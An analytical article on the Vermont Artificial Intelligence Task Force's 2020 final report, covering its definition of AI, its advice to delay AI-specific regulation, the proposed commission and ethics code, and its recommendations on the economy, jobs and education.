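# The Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force's final report of January 2020 and its recommendations

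## Who wrote the report, what was it asked, and how did it define AI?

The Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force was a temporary 14-member body that Vermont's legislature created in 2018 to study artificial intelligence (AI) and advise the state. In its final report, dated January 15, 2020, the Task Force advised against new AI-specific regulation for the time being, though a majority of its members expected more regulation would be needed later. It proposed a permanent, independent commission on AI and a code of ethics for all AI development and use in Vermont, by private business and government. It also recommended business incentives, education and retraining.

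### Act 137 and the members

Brian Cina, a Progressive member of the Vermont House from Burlington, was the sole sponsor of H.378, the bill that created the Task Force. He wanted to know more about AI before the state invited its development. When the House advanced the bill in March 2018, VTDigger (2018) described a six-member body that would recommend how the state should regulate, support and promote AI. By the time the governor signed the bill as Act 137 on May 21, 2018, the Task Force had grown to 14 seats.

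Act 137 gave the Task Force three subjects, which the Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* page still lists: the responsible growth of Vermont's emerging technology markets, the use of AI in state government, and state regulation of the AI field. The law therefore kept both purposes of the House bill, promotion and regulation.

The legislature also fixed what the final report had to contain:

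1. a summary of how AI had developed in Vermont and how people there were using it;
2. a proposed definition of AI;
3. a proposal on state regulation;
4. a proposal for responsible and ethical development, with an analysis of risks and benefits;
5. a recommendation on whether to set up a permanent commission.

The Task Force's leading proposal, a permanent commission, was a response to a question from the legislature. The law also required the final report to define AI.

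The task force's seats went to state agencies, organized labor, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the law, academia, engineering, medicine, students and social work. Mark Combs was chief technology officer of the Agency of Digital Services, which runs the state's computer systems, and Joe Segale headed policy, planning and research at the Agency of Transportation. John Dooley was a retired Vermont Supreme Court justice. Eugene Santos Jr. taught engineering at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and John Cohn was an IBM Fellow who worked on connected devices. Milo Cress was the student member. Cina, the bill's sponsor, also helped write the report, but held the social workers' seat and did not represent the House.

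Cina was not the only member who had dealt with the subject before. The Vermont Legislature's *H.378 (Act 137)* (2018) page lists four of the 14 members (Cina, Combs, Segale and Cress) as witnesses before the House Committee on Energy and Technology while the bill was pending. I would not make too much of this, since a small state has few people who know the subject and some agency officials would have testified on any such bill.

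### The timetable and the hearings

The original law allowed the Task Force ten meetings. It first met in September 2018, and by meeting monthly it would have reached that limit in June 2019. The legislature extended it in a general bill on boards and commissions, which the governor approved on June 17, 2019, according to the Vermont Legislature's *H.16 (Act 61)* (2019) page, only days before the Task Force was due to expire. The extension raised the limit to 15 meetings and moved the deadline for the final report to January 15, 2020.

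Press accounts describe the meetings as monthly, which can only be roughly right, because the law allowed 15 meetings and September 2018 to January 2020 spans 17 calendar months.

The Task Force heard expert witnesses and held five public hearings, but its final report gives conflicting dates for the hearings. They run from July to December 2019 in the transmittal letter and from May 30 to October 17 in the appendix. The appendix is the better guide, because someone listing the hearings has to look up each date, while a covering letter needs only a rough range. If the appendix is correct, the hearings began before the governor had approved the extension, when the Task Force was due to expire in about a month.

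The discrepancy doesn't affect any recommendation. Minutes would easily settle it, but the Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development posted none on the Task Force's official page, which has the mandate, the limit on meetings and a link to the final report. The missing minutes matter most for January 10, 2020, when the Task Force approved the final text, because the reasons for the last changes have to be inferred by comparing documents.

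### Was it the first?

People usually describe the Task Force's work as the first state inquiry into AI. In *Vermont Releases Report by Nation's First State-Led AI Taskforce*, a news release from Dartmouth's engineering school, Bonette called Vermont the first state to form a taskforce on the subject. The Task Force's own appendix is useful for checking this claim because it covers similar efforts in New York City, New York State, Alabama and California.

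Two of the four, New York State and Alabama, do not contradict the claim, because they created their AI commissions in 2019, a year after Act 137. New York City passed a law earlier, in January 2018, that set up a task force on automated decision systems (software city agencies use to make or support decisions about people). But New York City is not a state, and its task force had a narrower subject.

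California is harder to classify. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state body that reviews how California's government works, published a report on AI in November 2018, when Vermont's Task Force had been meeting for two months and was more than a year from finishing. California did not "form a taskforce" in Bonette's sense, because the Commission is a standing body that chose AI as a topic, but its work was still a state inquiry into AI.

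So the claim holds if it means the first AI task force that a state legislature created, and fails if it means the first state study of AI. Slone (2020), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine of the Council of State Governments, more cautiously put Vermont among the first states to weigh in on AI's benefits and risks. (Slone also dates the Task Force's creation to 2019, which is a year late.)

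### Two versions of the report

An earlier draft is easy to mistake for the final report. It is titled "Final Report 2019" and appears in a House committee's files under the date January 14, 2020, four days after the Task Force approved the final text.

It isn't clear which version legislators had. The House Committee on Energy and Technology scheduled testimony from Dooley and Cina from 10 a.m. to noon on January 16, and the agenda from the Vermont Legislature (2020) lists the item as a review of the "2019" Taskforce report. That matches the draft's title, but it could equally be a loose name for a report on work done mostly in 2019.

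The clearest difference between the two versions is in how they define AI.

### The definition, from consciousness to data

The people working on H.378 and its results used four definitions of AI over about three years. Cina's original bill described AI as technology that simulates human consciousness. This is a strange test for a law because nobody can check whether a machine simulates consciousness, though one can check whether it sorts job applications. One witness on the bill was Bruce Duncan, whose Terasem Movement Foundation in Bristol, Vermont, owns a robot called Bina48 and is testing the idea that human consciousness can be stored digitally (VTDigger, 2019). Any link between Duncan's work and the bill's wording is a guess.

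In Act 137 the legislature dropped consciousness from the definition of AI and referred instead to functions associated with human intelligence. This definition is easier to use because one can at least observe what a machine does, but what it covers changes over time. People once associated arithmetic with human intelligence, and hardly anyone now calls a pocket calculator AI.

For the earlier draft, the Task Force turned to the Merriam-Webster dictionary to define AI. The dictionary's entry at the time gave two senses: a branch of computer science that deals with simulating intelligent behavior, and the capability of a machine to imitate intelligent human behavior. Neither helps much in deciding whether a borderline system counts as AI, because both rely on the word "intelligent".

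In a written comment to the Task Force on January 7, 2020, three days before the approval vote, Mike Cole called the dictionary definition inadequate and recommended the one in the glossary of the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the EU guidelines). An expert group set up by the European Commission had published the guidelines in 2019. The final report uses a definition adapted from that glossary. The timing suggests that Cole's comment prompted the change, but the Task Force also modeled its proposed code of ethics on the EU guidelines, so it could have found the glossary without his comment.

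Cole did not get everything. The recommendation was to use the EU definition, and the Task Force shortened and loosened it. In paraphrase, the two compare like this:

| | EU guidelines | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Software, possibly with hardware, that humans designed | Systems, usually software |
| Goal | A complex goal | A particular goal |
| Input | Perceives its environment by acquiring data | The same |
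| Processing | Interprets the data, then reasons on the knowledge or processes the information drawn from it | Processes and interprets the information |
| Output | Decides on the best action for the goal and acts, physically or digitally | Takes an action, or imitates intelligent behavior |
| Method | May use symbolic rules or a learned numeric model | No counterpart |
| Adaptation | May adapt by analyzing the effects of its earlier actions | May learn and adapt in the same way |
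| AI as a discipline | Covers machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics | No counterpart |

Some of these cuts are harmless or even helpful. The EU guidelines needed a footnote to the words about human design, to allow for people who use AI techniques to improve an AI system's design. Vermont's definition avoids that problem by leaving those words out. Omitting the list of research fields matters little in a definition meant to identify systems.

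Other cuts do change what the definition covers. The EU definition requires a complex goal and a system that decides on the best action, while Vermont's allows any particular goal and any action. Vermont also cut the useful sentence on method, which made clear that a program following hand-written rules can count as AI just as a trained model can. That is still true under Vermont's wording, but the reader has to infer it.

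Vermont's one addition is the phrase about imitating intelligent behavior. The EU text has nothing like it, while the Merriam-Webster entry has nearly the same words, so it looks like a leftover from the draft. The phrase gives a reason to include programs that don't obviously "take an action", such as one that only labels X-ray images, but it also brings back the word "intelligent", which makes the definition circular.

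StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI ‘code of ethics’*, a news story from the week the report was published, wrongly states that the Task Force made its recommendations without agreeing on a concrete definition of AI. Both the draft and the final report contain one. Slone quoted the definition and traced it to the European expert group, which is right except that Vermont had edited it.

### Does it cover an autopilot?

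The Task Force remarked in its final report that people often confuse AI with autopilots, so it evidently did not consider an ordinary autopilot to be AI. The following illustration, which the Task Force did not work through itself, tests whether its definition also excludes autopilots.

A simple autopilot that holds an aircraft at 10,000 feet meets every requirement of Vermont's definition. It perceives its environment by acquiring data when it reads the outside air pressure. It processes and interprets that information when it works out that the aircraft is 200 feet too low. It then takes an action for a particular goal when it raises the nose to return to 10,000 feet. The autopilot doesn't learn, but it still qualifies because the definition's sentence on learning describes only what a system *can* do.

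A digital thermostat set to 68 degrees reads the room temperature, compares it with the setting, and turns on the furnace. About the only argument for excluding it from the definition is that a single comparison hardly counts as interpreting anything. That argument is weak, because the autopilot does the same kind of thing with more arithmetic.

The EU wording works better for both cases. Neither keeping a room at 68 degrees nor holding one altitude is a complex goal on any normal reading. An autopilot that flies a whole route and lands might qualify, which seems about right for a borderline case. Vermont removed the word "complex," which is vague but keeps furnaces out of AI policy.

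Making learning a requirement would have excluded the thermostat and the simple autopilot from the Task Force's definition. It would also have excluded a rule-based program that decides who gets a public benefit and a model that was trained once and then frozen, since neither adapts to the effects of its own earlier actions. A state has good reason to worry about both. The Task Force wanted no new regulation yet, and nobody has to obey a study's definition, so making it too broad was probably better than making it too narrow. Excessive breadth becomes a bigger problem when legal duties depend on the definition, and Vermont later wrote it into state law with little change.

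## Why did it advise against new AI regulation, and what did it propose instead?

The Task Force advised against new, specific state regulation of AI "at this time". A majority of its members also acknowledged that existing rules covered AI applications and that the state would need more rules. The recommendation was therefore about timing and did not reject AI regulation altogether.

The word "specific" matters too. StateScoop reported in the same week that Vermont had no legislation regulating AI. Both this report and the majority can be right, despite seeming to conflict, because Vermont lacked a law written for AI but had general laws that could still apply to its use. For example, a landlord who turns tenants away because of their race breaks housing law whether a person or a program picks the tenants, even if the law doesn't mention AI.

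### The reasons for waiting

The Task Force gave four grounds in its final report, and they are not equally good.

The report first cited the difficulty of regulating AI across existing legal doctrines. In a driverless car crash, for example, liability for negligence depends on whether somebody was careless, and product liability depends on whether the car was defective, while traffic law mostly assumes a licensed human driver. A general AI statute would have to fit with all of these, and with the law on medical malpractice, lending and employment. This is a decent argument against one big AI law, but a much weaker one against changing a single doctrine where AI has caused a specific problem.

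Regulators also lacked expertise and information in 2020, since the companies building these systems surely knew far more about them than any state office did. But a legislature can fix a shortage of information by requiring disclosure. New York City was considering a bill to do this in the month the Task Force finished. The bill, introduced by Council Member Peter Koo, would have made the city report every year on each automated decision system its agencies used, including what the system was meant to measure and what decisions came out of it. According to a law firm's blog, Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020), the co-chairs of the city's own task force acknowledged at a January hearing the criticism that their recommendations had not gone far enough. The council's technology committee then put the bill off to the next session. New York had no such law yet either, but the bill shows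 that a state could regulate lightly in order to learn, so ignorance is a poor reason to rule out this kind of regulation.

The Task Force also acknowledged that it had too little time to study rules for driverless cars, so it made no recommendation on them. The lack of time gave the legislature no reason to wait, because the legislature could have asked someone else to do the work.

The last reason was that a permanent commission would be a better forum for these questions than a temporary body, and most of the case depends on this. A commission could build up expertise, take the time that the Task Force didn't have, and go through the legal doctrines one by one. But this also makes the advice to wait conditional on creating the commission. If the legislature waited without creating one, it wouldn't get the work that justified the delay.

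The phrase "at this time" also sets no date for revisiting the decision. Because the field keeps changing, a state can always conclude that it is too early to decide. The *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025), by the state's later advisory body on AI, still made no specific recommendation on where in state government to put regulatory authority over AI, because models for regulating it "continue to evolve".

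### Cohn's argument: regulate the use

John Cohn, the IBM Fellow on the Task Force, gave StateScoop a different argument. He said that regulating algorithms, or how companies do research and development, could unintentionally hold back innovation and business growth in the state. He wanted lawmakers to regulate applications of the technology instead, such as public-safety products or autonomous vehicles.

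This is not among the four grounds in the final report. Those concern whether Vermont was ready to regulate, while Cohn was talking about what it should regulate once it did. The two positions are reasonably compatible, and the majority's remark about AI *applications* somewhat supports Cohn's. But the Task Force's stated grounds were mostly about its own and the state's lack of preparation, whereas the press coverage alone would suggest that it held back mainly to protect innovation.

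Taken at face value, Cohn's argument doesn't support waiting. If regulation should target uses rather than algorithms, a state can begin with the use that worries it most. The European Union later did largely this with its AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, and sorts AI systems into classes by risk. In its consultation paper on the law, reproduced in a submission by the digital rights organization Access Now, the EU calls this a "risk-based approach".

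Algorithms were also easier to distinguish from their uses in 2020, when developers typically built each system for one job. A company that trains a general-purpose model today makes choices that affect thousands of uses, and rules for each individual use may come too late to influence those choices.

### The dangers it listed anyway

The Task Force advised waiting on new regulation even though its final report listed risks to civil liberties from biased data, surveillance, and the use of AI in criminal justice, housing and health.

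Several of the others stem from biased data. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than the rest of a city, they will make more arrests there. A program trained on arrest records will then rate its residents as riskier, even if they commit crimes at the same rate as everyone else. If the police use those ratings to decide where to patrol, they will make still more arrests there, and the next version of the program will be trained on those arrests.

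Existing rules dealt with such risks only partly. Housing law forbids discrimination, but a rejected tenant rarely finds out that software produced the rejection, and so has little evidence to take to a lawyer. Surveillance is harder to address because much of the older law developed when watching somebody took a person's time, a limit that networks of facial recognition cameras remove. Europeans also saw a gap here. In *EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Madiega (2019) reported calls for a proper legal framework for facial recognition.

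The list of dangers is therefore in some tension with the advice to wait. The Task Force again proposed the permanent body as the solution, saying Vermont needed it to avoid losses of civil liberties and jobs as the technology developed.

### A commission that could advise but not command

The proposed Commission would be permanent and independent. It would monitor how people in Vermont followed the proposed Code, keep the Code up to date, recommend laws and report every year. American legislatures often let agencies write binding rules, but the Commission would have no power to make rules or impose penalties. If it thought a practice should be illegal, it would have to persuade the legislature.

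Eugene Santos Jr., the Dartmouth engineering professor on the Task Force, argued for a single body. "AI is crosscutting," he told StateScoop, and he worried that separate agencies would write conflicting policies. He wanted an independent agency to which officials and the public could bring ideas, questions and concerns.

Santos's worry that agencies would adopt different policies is reasonable. A transportation agency and a health agency might both buy software that scores people, and there is no good reason for one to explain its scores to the public while the other keeps them secret. Small agencies also can't each hire an AI expert, so sharing a few makes sense in a state the size of Vermont. But an advisory body can only offer every agency the same policy, and can't stop an agency from adopting a different one.

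Bonette reported in the Dartmouth news release that Santos thought the Commission could help counter bad actors as well as give advice and propose legislation. It's hard to see how it would do much about bad actors except by proposing legislation, since otherwise a company that meant to misuse AI would at worst face criticism in an annual report.

The lack of power also affects the Commission's everyday work, because monitoring a code that covers every developer and user of AI in the state requires finding out what systems they run. State agencies would probably cooperate, but a private firm with something embarrassing to hide could decline, leaving the Commission with the same shortage of information that the Task Force had given as a reason for not regulating.

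The Commission could still help legislators, who have many other subjects to deal with, by following AI and bringing them draft laws. But it was a way of preparing for regulation and could not replace it in the meantime.

### The proposed Code

The Task Force wrote the proposed Code to guide private business as well as government. It took the Code's structure from the EU guidelines, which move from general values to practical requirements in three layers.

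At the top are five fundamental rights: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy, equality and citizens' rights.

Below them come four ethical principles:

- *Respect for human autonomy*: people should stay able to make their own decisions, without a system deceiving or manipulating them.
- *Prevention of harm*: systems should not cause harm or make existing harm worse.
- *Fairness*: people should share benefits and costs justly, and should be able to contest a decision.
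- *Explicability*: people should be able to find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists seven practical requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

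The Task Force called the Code a draft, which the proposed Commission was to revise as a working document. This was sensible for a code about a fast-moving technology, but it left the Code dependent on a body that did not exist yet.

### What the Code lost on the way from Brussels

The expert group in Brussels had more resources than the Task Force did. It published a first draft of its guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the guidelines in April 2019. Borrowing them was a good decision for a temporary body in a small state, but they relied on several things that Vermont did not or could not copy.

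The proposed Code has no counterpart to the European group's assessment list, which turned the group's seven requirements into questions that a developer can work through for a particular system. Organizations tried the list out from June 26 to December 1, 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020, six months after the Task Force had finished. The proposed Commission could have adapted that version. But without a list like this, a company that wanted to follow the Code would have to work out for itself what "fairness" meant for its product.

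The voluntary guidelines would also have had much less binding law behind them in Vermont than in Europe. The European group held that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and it wrote its guidance for companies that already had to obey the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. That regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Vermont had no general privacy law of that kind in 2020.

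The five rights are also harder to apply in an American state. For the European group, they referred to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose first article is about human dignity. The US Constitution never uses the word "dignity", and most of its rights restrain governments, not companies. A Vermont business could read the Code, agree with all five rights, and still not know what they required of it.

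Europeans were already treating the guidelines as a beginning. Access Now had a staff member on the expert group and supported the group's aims, but in *Laying down the law on AI* it stressed that voluntary guidelines could "only be a first step". Madiega's briefing of September 2019 reported calls for binding transparency rules and for common requirements on assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, had announced that she would propose legislation, according to *European Parliamentary Research Service Issues a Briefing Paper* on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The Task Force probably knew some of this, because a footnote in its final report appears to cite Madiega's briefing. In February 2020, a month after Vermont's report, the European Commission published a white paper on its approach to AI, which drew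 largely on the expert group's work.

The Task Force borrowed the ethical part of a European program that was already on its way to becoming law, so the European example does not support an ethics code as an alternative to legislation. This does not show that the Task Force was wrong to wait, since Vermont had far fewer people to draft rules and the EU's act did not come into force until 2024.

### Cole's objection

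In a comment of January 7, 2020, Mike Cole objected that the Task Force had cut too much from the European text. He said the shortened Code had lost important points, such as the duty not to undermine democratic processes.

The EU guidelines place that duty under the right concerned with democracy, and state that AI systems must not undermine democratic processes, human deliberation or voting systems. A firm that sells software for flooding a town's public consultation with comments from invented residents could claim, perhaps sincerely, to respect democracy, but it would struggle to deny that it was undermining a democratic process.

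Democracy remained one of the five rights in the published Code, and StateScoop's account of the text also mentions the rights to vote and to protest. But a list of what citizens may do is a poor substitute for a limit on what developers may do, which was Cole's concern. The duty would have added one sentence to the Code, so brevity is a weak reason for leaving it out.

### A code without enforcement

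The Task Force proposed no way to enforce the Code, which follows from its advice against new, specific regulation. A code with penalties that applied to every business using AI would have been such a regulation, and a very broad one. It would have faced the same obstacles, because an enforcer needs expertise, information and a clear idea of how the new duties fit with existing ones.

The code's wording is also too vague to enforce as written. A court could not sensibly fine a company for failing to foster "societal well-being", for example. The proposed Commission would first have to turn the requirements into tests that a company can pass or fail. In the meantime, an unenforced code can still give careful companies a list of things to check, and give journalists and legislators a standard to hold companies to.

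This reasoning works for private business but much less well for the state's own software, because a government can control what it buys by putting conditions in the contract, without regulating anybody. In 2020, Vermont could have made a version of the Code binding on its own agencies without imposing any new duty on private companies that didn't want to sell to the state. It did something close to this later, when the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Council's *State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2023) set minimum requirements for AI systems that the state uses.

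### An illustration: flagging benefit claims for fraud

In a hypothetical case that the Task Force did not discuss, a state agency buys software that reads claims for a public benefit and flags those that look fraudulent. All seven requirements of the proposed Code would apply.

| Requirement | What the agency would have to do |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Have a caseworker review each flag, with the time and authority to overrule it |
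| Technical robustness and safety | Test the software on past claims and have a fallback for when it fails |
| Privacy and data governance | Check that the records are accurate and limit who can see them |
| Transparency | Tell claimants that software flagged them, and explain why in plain words |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Compare how often the software wrongly flags different groups |
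| Societal and environmental well-being | Consider whether honest people will stop applying |
| Accountability | Allow an audit and give claimants a way to have mistakes corrected |

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims in a year, 100 of them fraudulent, and the software catches 80 of those. Of the 9,900 honest claims, 7,900 come from people who filed in English, and the software wrongly flags 4 percent of these, or 316. The other 2,000 come from people who used an interpreter, and it wrongly flags 9 percent of these, or 180. In total, the software flags 576 claims, of which only 80, about one in seven, are fraudulent.

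If the agency stops payment on every flagged claim, 496 honest people lose their money, at least for a while. The oversight requirement is meant to prevent this. The fairness requirement concerns the gap between 4 and 9 percent, but the Code sets no numerical limit, so the agency could reply that some gap is unavoidable and that this one is small enough. The vendor might add that it can't explain the flags without revealing trade secrets, which would weaken the transparency requirement too.

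If the agency never tested the software or reviewed the flags, it would breach the Code in several ways, but the Code would impose no penalty. If the proposed Commission found out, it could describe the case in its annual report and recommend a law, but it could not order the agency to switch off the software or pay anyone back.

The claimants would have to rely on older law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution requires states to offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. If this rule covers the program, a person whom the software flagged by mistake has a good chance of winning. But the hearing would correct only that person's claim, and the software would stay in use. To challenge a pattern of errors across groups, claimants would need each group's error rate, which nobody in this example has calculated.

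## What did it recommend for the economy, government services, work and education?

Act 137 also called for the Task Force to consider how Vermont's technology markets could grow. The Task Force first looked at the AI already in the state. It found small AI firms with one product each, and organizations that used AI but didn't make it, including the University of Vermont (UVM) Medical Center and the town of Manchester, which had automated cameras for filming sports. State government and the police used little AI.

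The final report cites a VTDigger article that gives more detail on uses of AI in Vermont. Bob Sunderland, a dairy farmer in Bridport, bought four milking robots in 2017 for about $200,000 each. They locate a cow's teats with a laser, and their software predicts the best time to breed her. His milk production had since risen by about 15 percent, and he no longer had to fill milking jobs that few people wanted. The Agency of Transportation was working with Safwan Wshah, a UVM computer scientist, on software to map road signs from photographs taken from a van. South Burlington used an app to survey residents about matters like snow plowing and analyze their answers for city officials. Burlington's police chief said the city would need ethical guidelines and a public debate before its officers used AI.

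These findings cover only the uses that people told the Task Force about. Cina acknowledged this limit to VTDigger, saying, "Unethical people don't report themselves to the government." James Duff Lyall, who directed the ACLU of Vermont and sat on the Task Force, said that public schools were using technology to monitor social media.

The final report has no estimate of what AI would cost or earn the state. The Joint Fiscal Office, which prepares such estimates for the legislature, thought it was too early to make one.

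### Help for small firms

Vermont loses many young graduates to other states, and the Task Force hoped that a local AI industry would give some of them a reason to stay. The state was already using AI to attract new residents. Faraday, a marketing company in Burlington, combined census and commercial data to identify the kinds of people likely to move to Vermont, and the state's economic development department then advertised to them on Facebook and LinkedIn.

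The most concrete business proposal was for firms to get low-cost computing through UVM. Training a model takes a lot of computer time, and the Task Force put the commercial price at about $10,000 a month. That is $120,000 a year, about what a small firm might pay an engineer.

It also proposed shared workspace, mentoring, small grants to towns and firms, and hackathons (short events at which programmers build prototypes together). The grants to towns may be the best idea, because a firm with one product needs customers more than workspace, and a town with a little money to experiment could be its first customer. Hackathons are cheap, but graduates who enjoy them may still leave Vermont for work.

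None of the proposals includes a budget, although a funding request followed in 2020. This is a weakness because the legislature would have to fund them. The Task Force could have estimated costs roughly even without the Joint Fiscal Office. For example, ten firms that each avoided a $10,000 monthly bill would together save $1.2 million a year. The cost to the University of Vermont would depend on whether it had idle machines or had to buy more, which its staff could have told the Task Force.

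The general approach has lasted. Brookings, a Washington think tank, advised states in its November 2026 article *How new governors and legislators can ready their states* to build their AI economies on workforce skills, adoption by industry and physical infrastructure.

### AI in state agencies

The Task Force recommended that the Agency of Digital Services promote and assess AI across state agencies. One technical office can do this more cheaply than a dozen departments can. Wshah said that a job in the road-sign project that used to take hours now took seconds, which shows why a state might want help from AI.

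But promoting a system can conflict with assessing it. An office that has spent a year persuading a department to buy a system has a reason to judge it leniently. The Faraday project would have been a good test. A promoter would ask how many people moved to Vermont after seeing the advertisements. An assessor should also ask who never saw them, because software that learns from past movers may well select similar people. The proposed Commission could have provided an outside check, but only if the legislature created it.

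### The growth figure

To show what was at stake, the Task Force reported that AI could raise world output by 16 percent by 2030. It converted this to 1.6 percent a year, apparently by dividing by ten. Because growth compounds, the annual rate would be about 1.5 percent over ten years, or about 1.2 percent over twelve.

The 16 percent comes from *Notes from the AI frontier*, a 2018 simulation by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The gain covers the twelve years from 2018 to 2030, and McKinsey gave the annual figure as 1.2 percent. The Task Force therefore overstated the yearly gain by a third, though none of its recommendations depend on that number.

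An annual average was a poor way to present this forecast, because McKinsey expected a slow start, with AI contributing at least three times as much to growth by 2030 as in the first five years. It also expected results to differ greatly between companies. Those that absorbed AI early and fully might double their cash flow by 2030, while those that never adopted it might lose about 20 percent of theirs. Vermont is a state of small firms, so that gap matters more there than the world average, and it's a better argument for the Task Force's grants than the 16 percent figure.

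### How many jobs?

The Task Force found estimates of job losses ranging from 9 to 47 percent, which it thought were likely inflated. Vermont has roughly 300,000 payroll jobs, so those estimates would mean losing about 27,000 to 141,000 jobs.

The two ends of the range measure different things. The 47 percent is from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who rated whole occupations by how vulnerable they were to automation. *The Future of Work* (Fleming, Clarke and colleagues, 2019), which the Task Force cited, called this number a "theoretical upper bound" that the business press had turned into a forecast. Frey and Osborne hadn't estimated how many occupations employers would actually automate. The 9 percent matches a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That study looked at the separate tasks within each job and got a much lower number because most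 jobs include something that is hard to automate.

Even a correct count of tasks doesn't determine how many people lose their jobs. Suppose software takes over 40 percent of the work in a town office of five people, the equivalent of two jobs. The town could lay off two people, cutting 40 percent of the jobs, or it could cut none and use the extra time to answer its mail on time.

The Task Force was right to distrust the high estimates as forecasts. Its claim that the greater risk was to mid-wage jobs is less well supported, because two studies it cited have conflicting findings on this.

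Fleming and colleagues, who all worked for IBM, analyzed 170 million American job advertisements from 2010 to 2017. They found that employers had moved tasks out of mid-wage jobs. Of every five tasks moved, four went to low-wage jobs and one to a high-wage job. Over the same period, low-wage workers gained about $600 a year more in pay than mid-wage workers did, and high-wage workers gained about $1,200 more. These findings support the Task Force, but few employers had adopted modern AI by then, so much of the change could have come from older software, robots and ordinary reorganization.

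For the mid-wage claim, the Task Force cited *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), a Brookings study of AI's future effects whose findings differed from the claim. The study used a method by Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Webb collected about 16,400 AI patents and extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from their titles. He then searched for the same pairs in the US Department of Labor's descriptions of each occupation's tasks. The greater the overlap, the higher the occupation's "exposure" to AI.

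Exposure rose with pay and peaked at the 90th percentile of wages, well above the middle. Some of the scores, in standard deviations from the average job and rounded, were:

| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Average wage, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 3.0 | $71,000 |
| Sales managers | 2.8 | $135,000 |
| Computer programmers | 2.0 | $85,000 |
| Registered nurses | 0.4 | $72,000 |
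| Plumbers | 0.2 | $57,000 |
| Web developers | −0.1 | $74,000 |
| Restaurant cooks | −1.4 | $25,000 |

The method is clever but rough. It rates programmers as highly exposed to AI but web developers, who also write code, as slightly below average, which is hard to believe. Muro and colleagues also warned that AI might help exposed workers rather than replace them. Still, a reader who followed the Task Force's footnote to the study would worry more about sales managers than about plumbers.

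Later evidence on programming has favored Muro and colleagues. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported from payroll records that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost a fifth since late 2022, while older developers had mostly kept their jobs. Employment had also fallen among young people in customer service, which pays much less, so the mid-wage forecast wasn't entirely wrong, and a worker's age may matter as much as the wage. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) expected the effects on the labor market to be "uneven, not uniform", and recommended targeted policy over sweeping intervention.

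### Seguino's testimony on who gets the gains

Stephanie Seguino, an economist at the University of Vermont, testified to the Task Force that workers won't necessarily benefit if AI makes them more productive. She described four ways to share the gains.

The following illustration is not hers, and it uses the four outcomes that economists usually list. Ten people each work 40 hours a week and together make 1,000 units, which sell for $20 each. New software lets them make 10 percent more per hour. Leaving aside the cost of materials and of the software, the firm could:

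- *raise wages*: it sells the extra 100 units and pays each worker $200 more a week;
- *shorten hours*: everyone makes the old output in a little over 36 hours, for the same weekly pay;
- *cut prices*: it sells 1,100 units for the old total of $20,000, or about $18.18 each;
- *keep the profit*: the owner takes the extra $2,000 a week.

If the firm can't sell more units, the owner can still profit by laying off one worker and having the other nine make nearly the same amount. Which outcome occurs depends on how hard it is to find staff, how much competition the firm faces, whether there is a union, and what the law requires, rather than on the software.

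Seguino's testimony covered several ways to redistribute some of the gain from automation. A higher minimum wage gives more to the lowest-paid workers who keep their jobs, but it doesn't help those who lose them, and it makes machines cheaper relative to workers. Separately from the task force's work, Vermont's legislature raised the minimum wage in February 2020, overriding the governor's veto.

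A robot tax charges employers who replace people with machines, but it is hard to decide what counts as replacement. Sunderland's milking robots replaced human labor, though some of that labor was hard to find, so taxing them would penalize a farm for solving a staff shortage. In a small state acting alone, the tax could also drive firms away.

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. It would reach people whom the other remedies would not help, but paying $500 a month to each of Vermont's roughly 620,000 residents would cost about $3.7 billion a year, more than half of the state budget in 2020. The federal government is in a much better position to try it.

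The Task Force heard all this but recommended nothing on inequality. That is partly excusable, because none of the remedies is specific to AI and two of the three would be very hard for Vermont to adopt alone. But even without choosing a remedy, it could have asked the Joint Fiscal Office to track how the gains were divided, or told the proposed Commission to report on wages.

The omission also made the report's economic case lopsided, because the McKinsey Global Institute had warned about pay as well as forecasting growth. In its simulation, the share of all wages that went to people in repetitive jobs or jobs requiring few digital skills fell from 33 percent to 20 percent. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a survey of such work, includes a later and far more extreme scenario by Korinek and Suh, in which machines take over all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent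 a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. The scenario relies on strong assumptions and is not a prediction about Vermont, but it shows that output and wages can move in opposite directions, which was Seguino's concern.

### Schools and retraining

The Task Force addressed work through education. It recommended teaching pupils about AI, preparing teachers to do so, and informing the public about AI's opportunities and risks. The proposed Commission would take part in this outreach. The Task Force also recommended retraining courses for adults whose jobs were changing.

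The Task Force was less sure how much of this the state should require. Its earlier draft used "mandated" in these proposals, but the final report dropped the word in one place and kept it in another. That could be a deliberate compromise or an unfinished edit, and without minutes there is no way to tell. The difference matters because a mandate would oblige a school to find a suitable teacher rather than let it wait until it has one.

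The number of teachers trained would also affect the budget. Vermont has around 300 public schools. If each sent one teacher on a five-day course and paid a substitute $100 a day, the substitutes would cost $150,000, not including the course itself. That isn't much for a state, but the total would be much higher if every teacher had to attend, and the Task Force didn't say who would pay.

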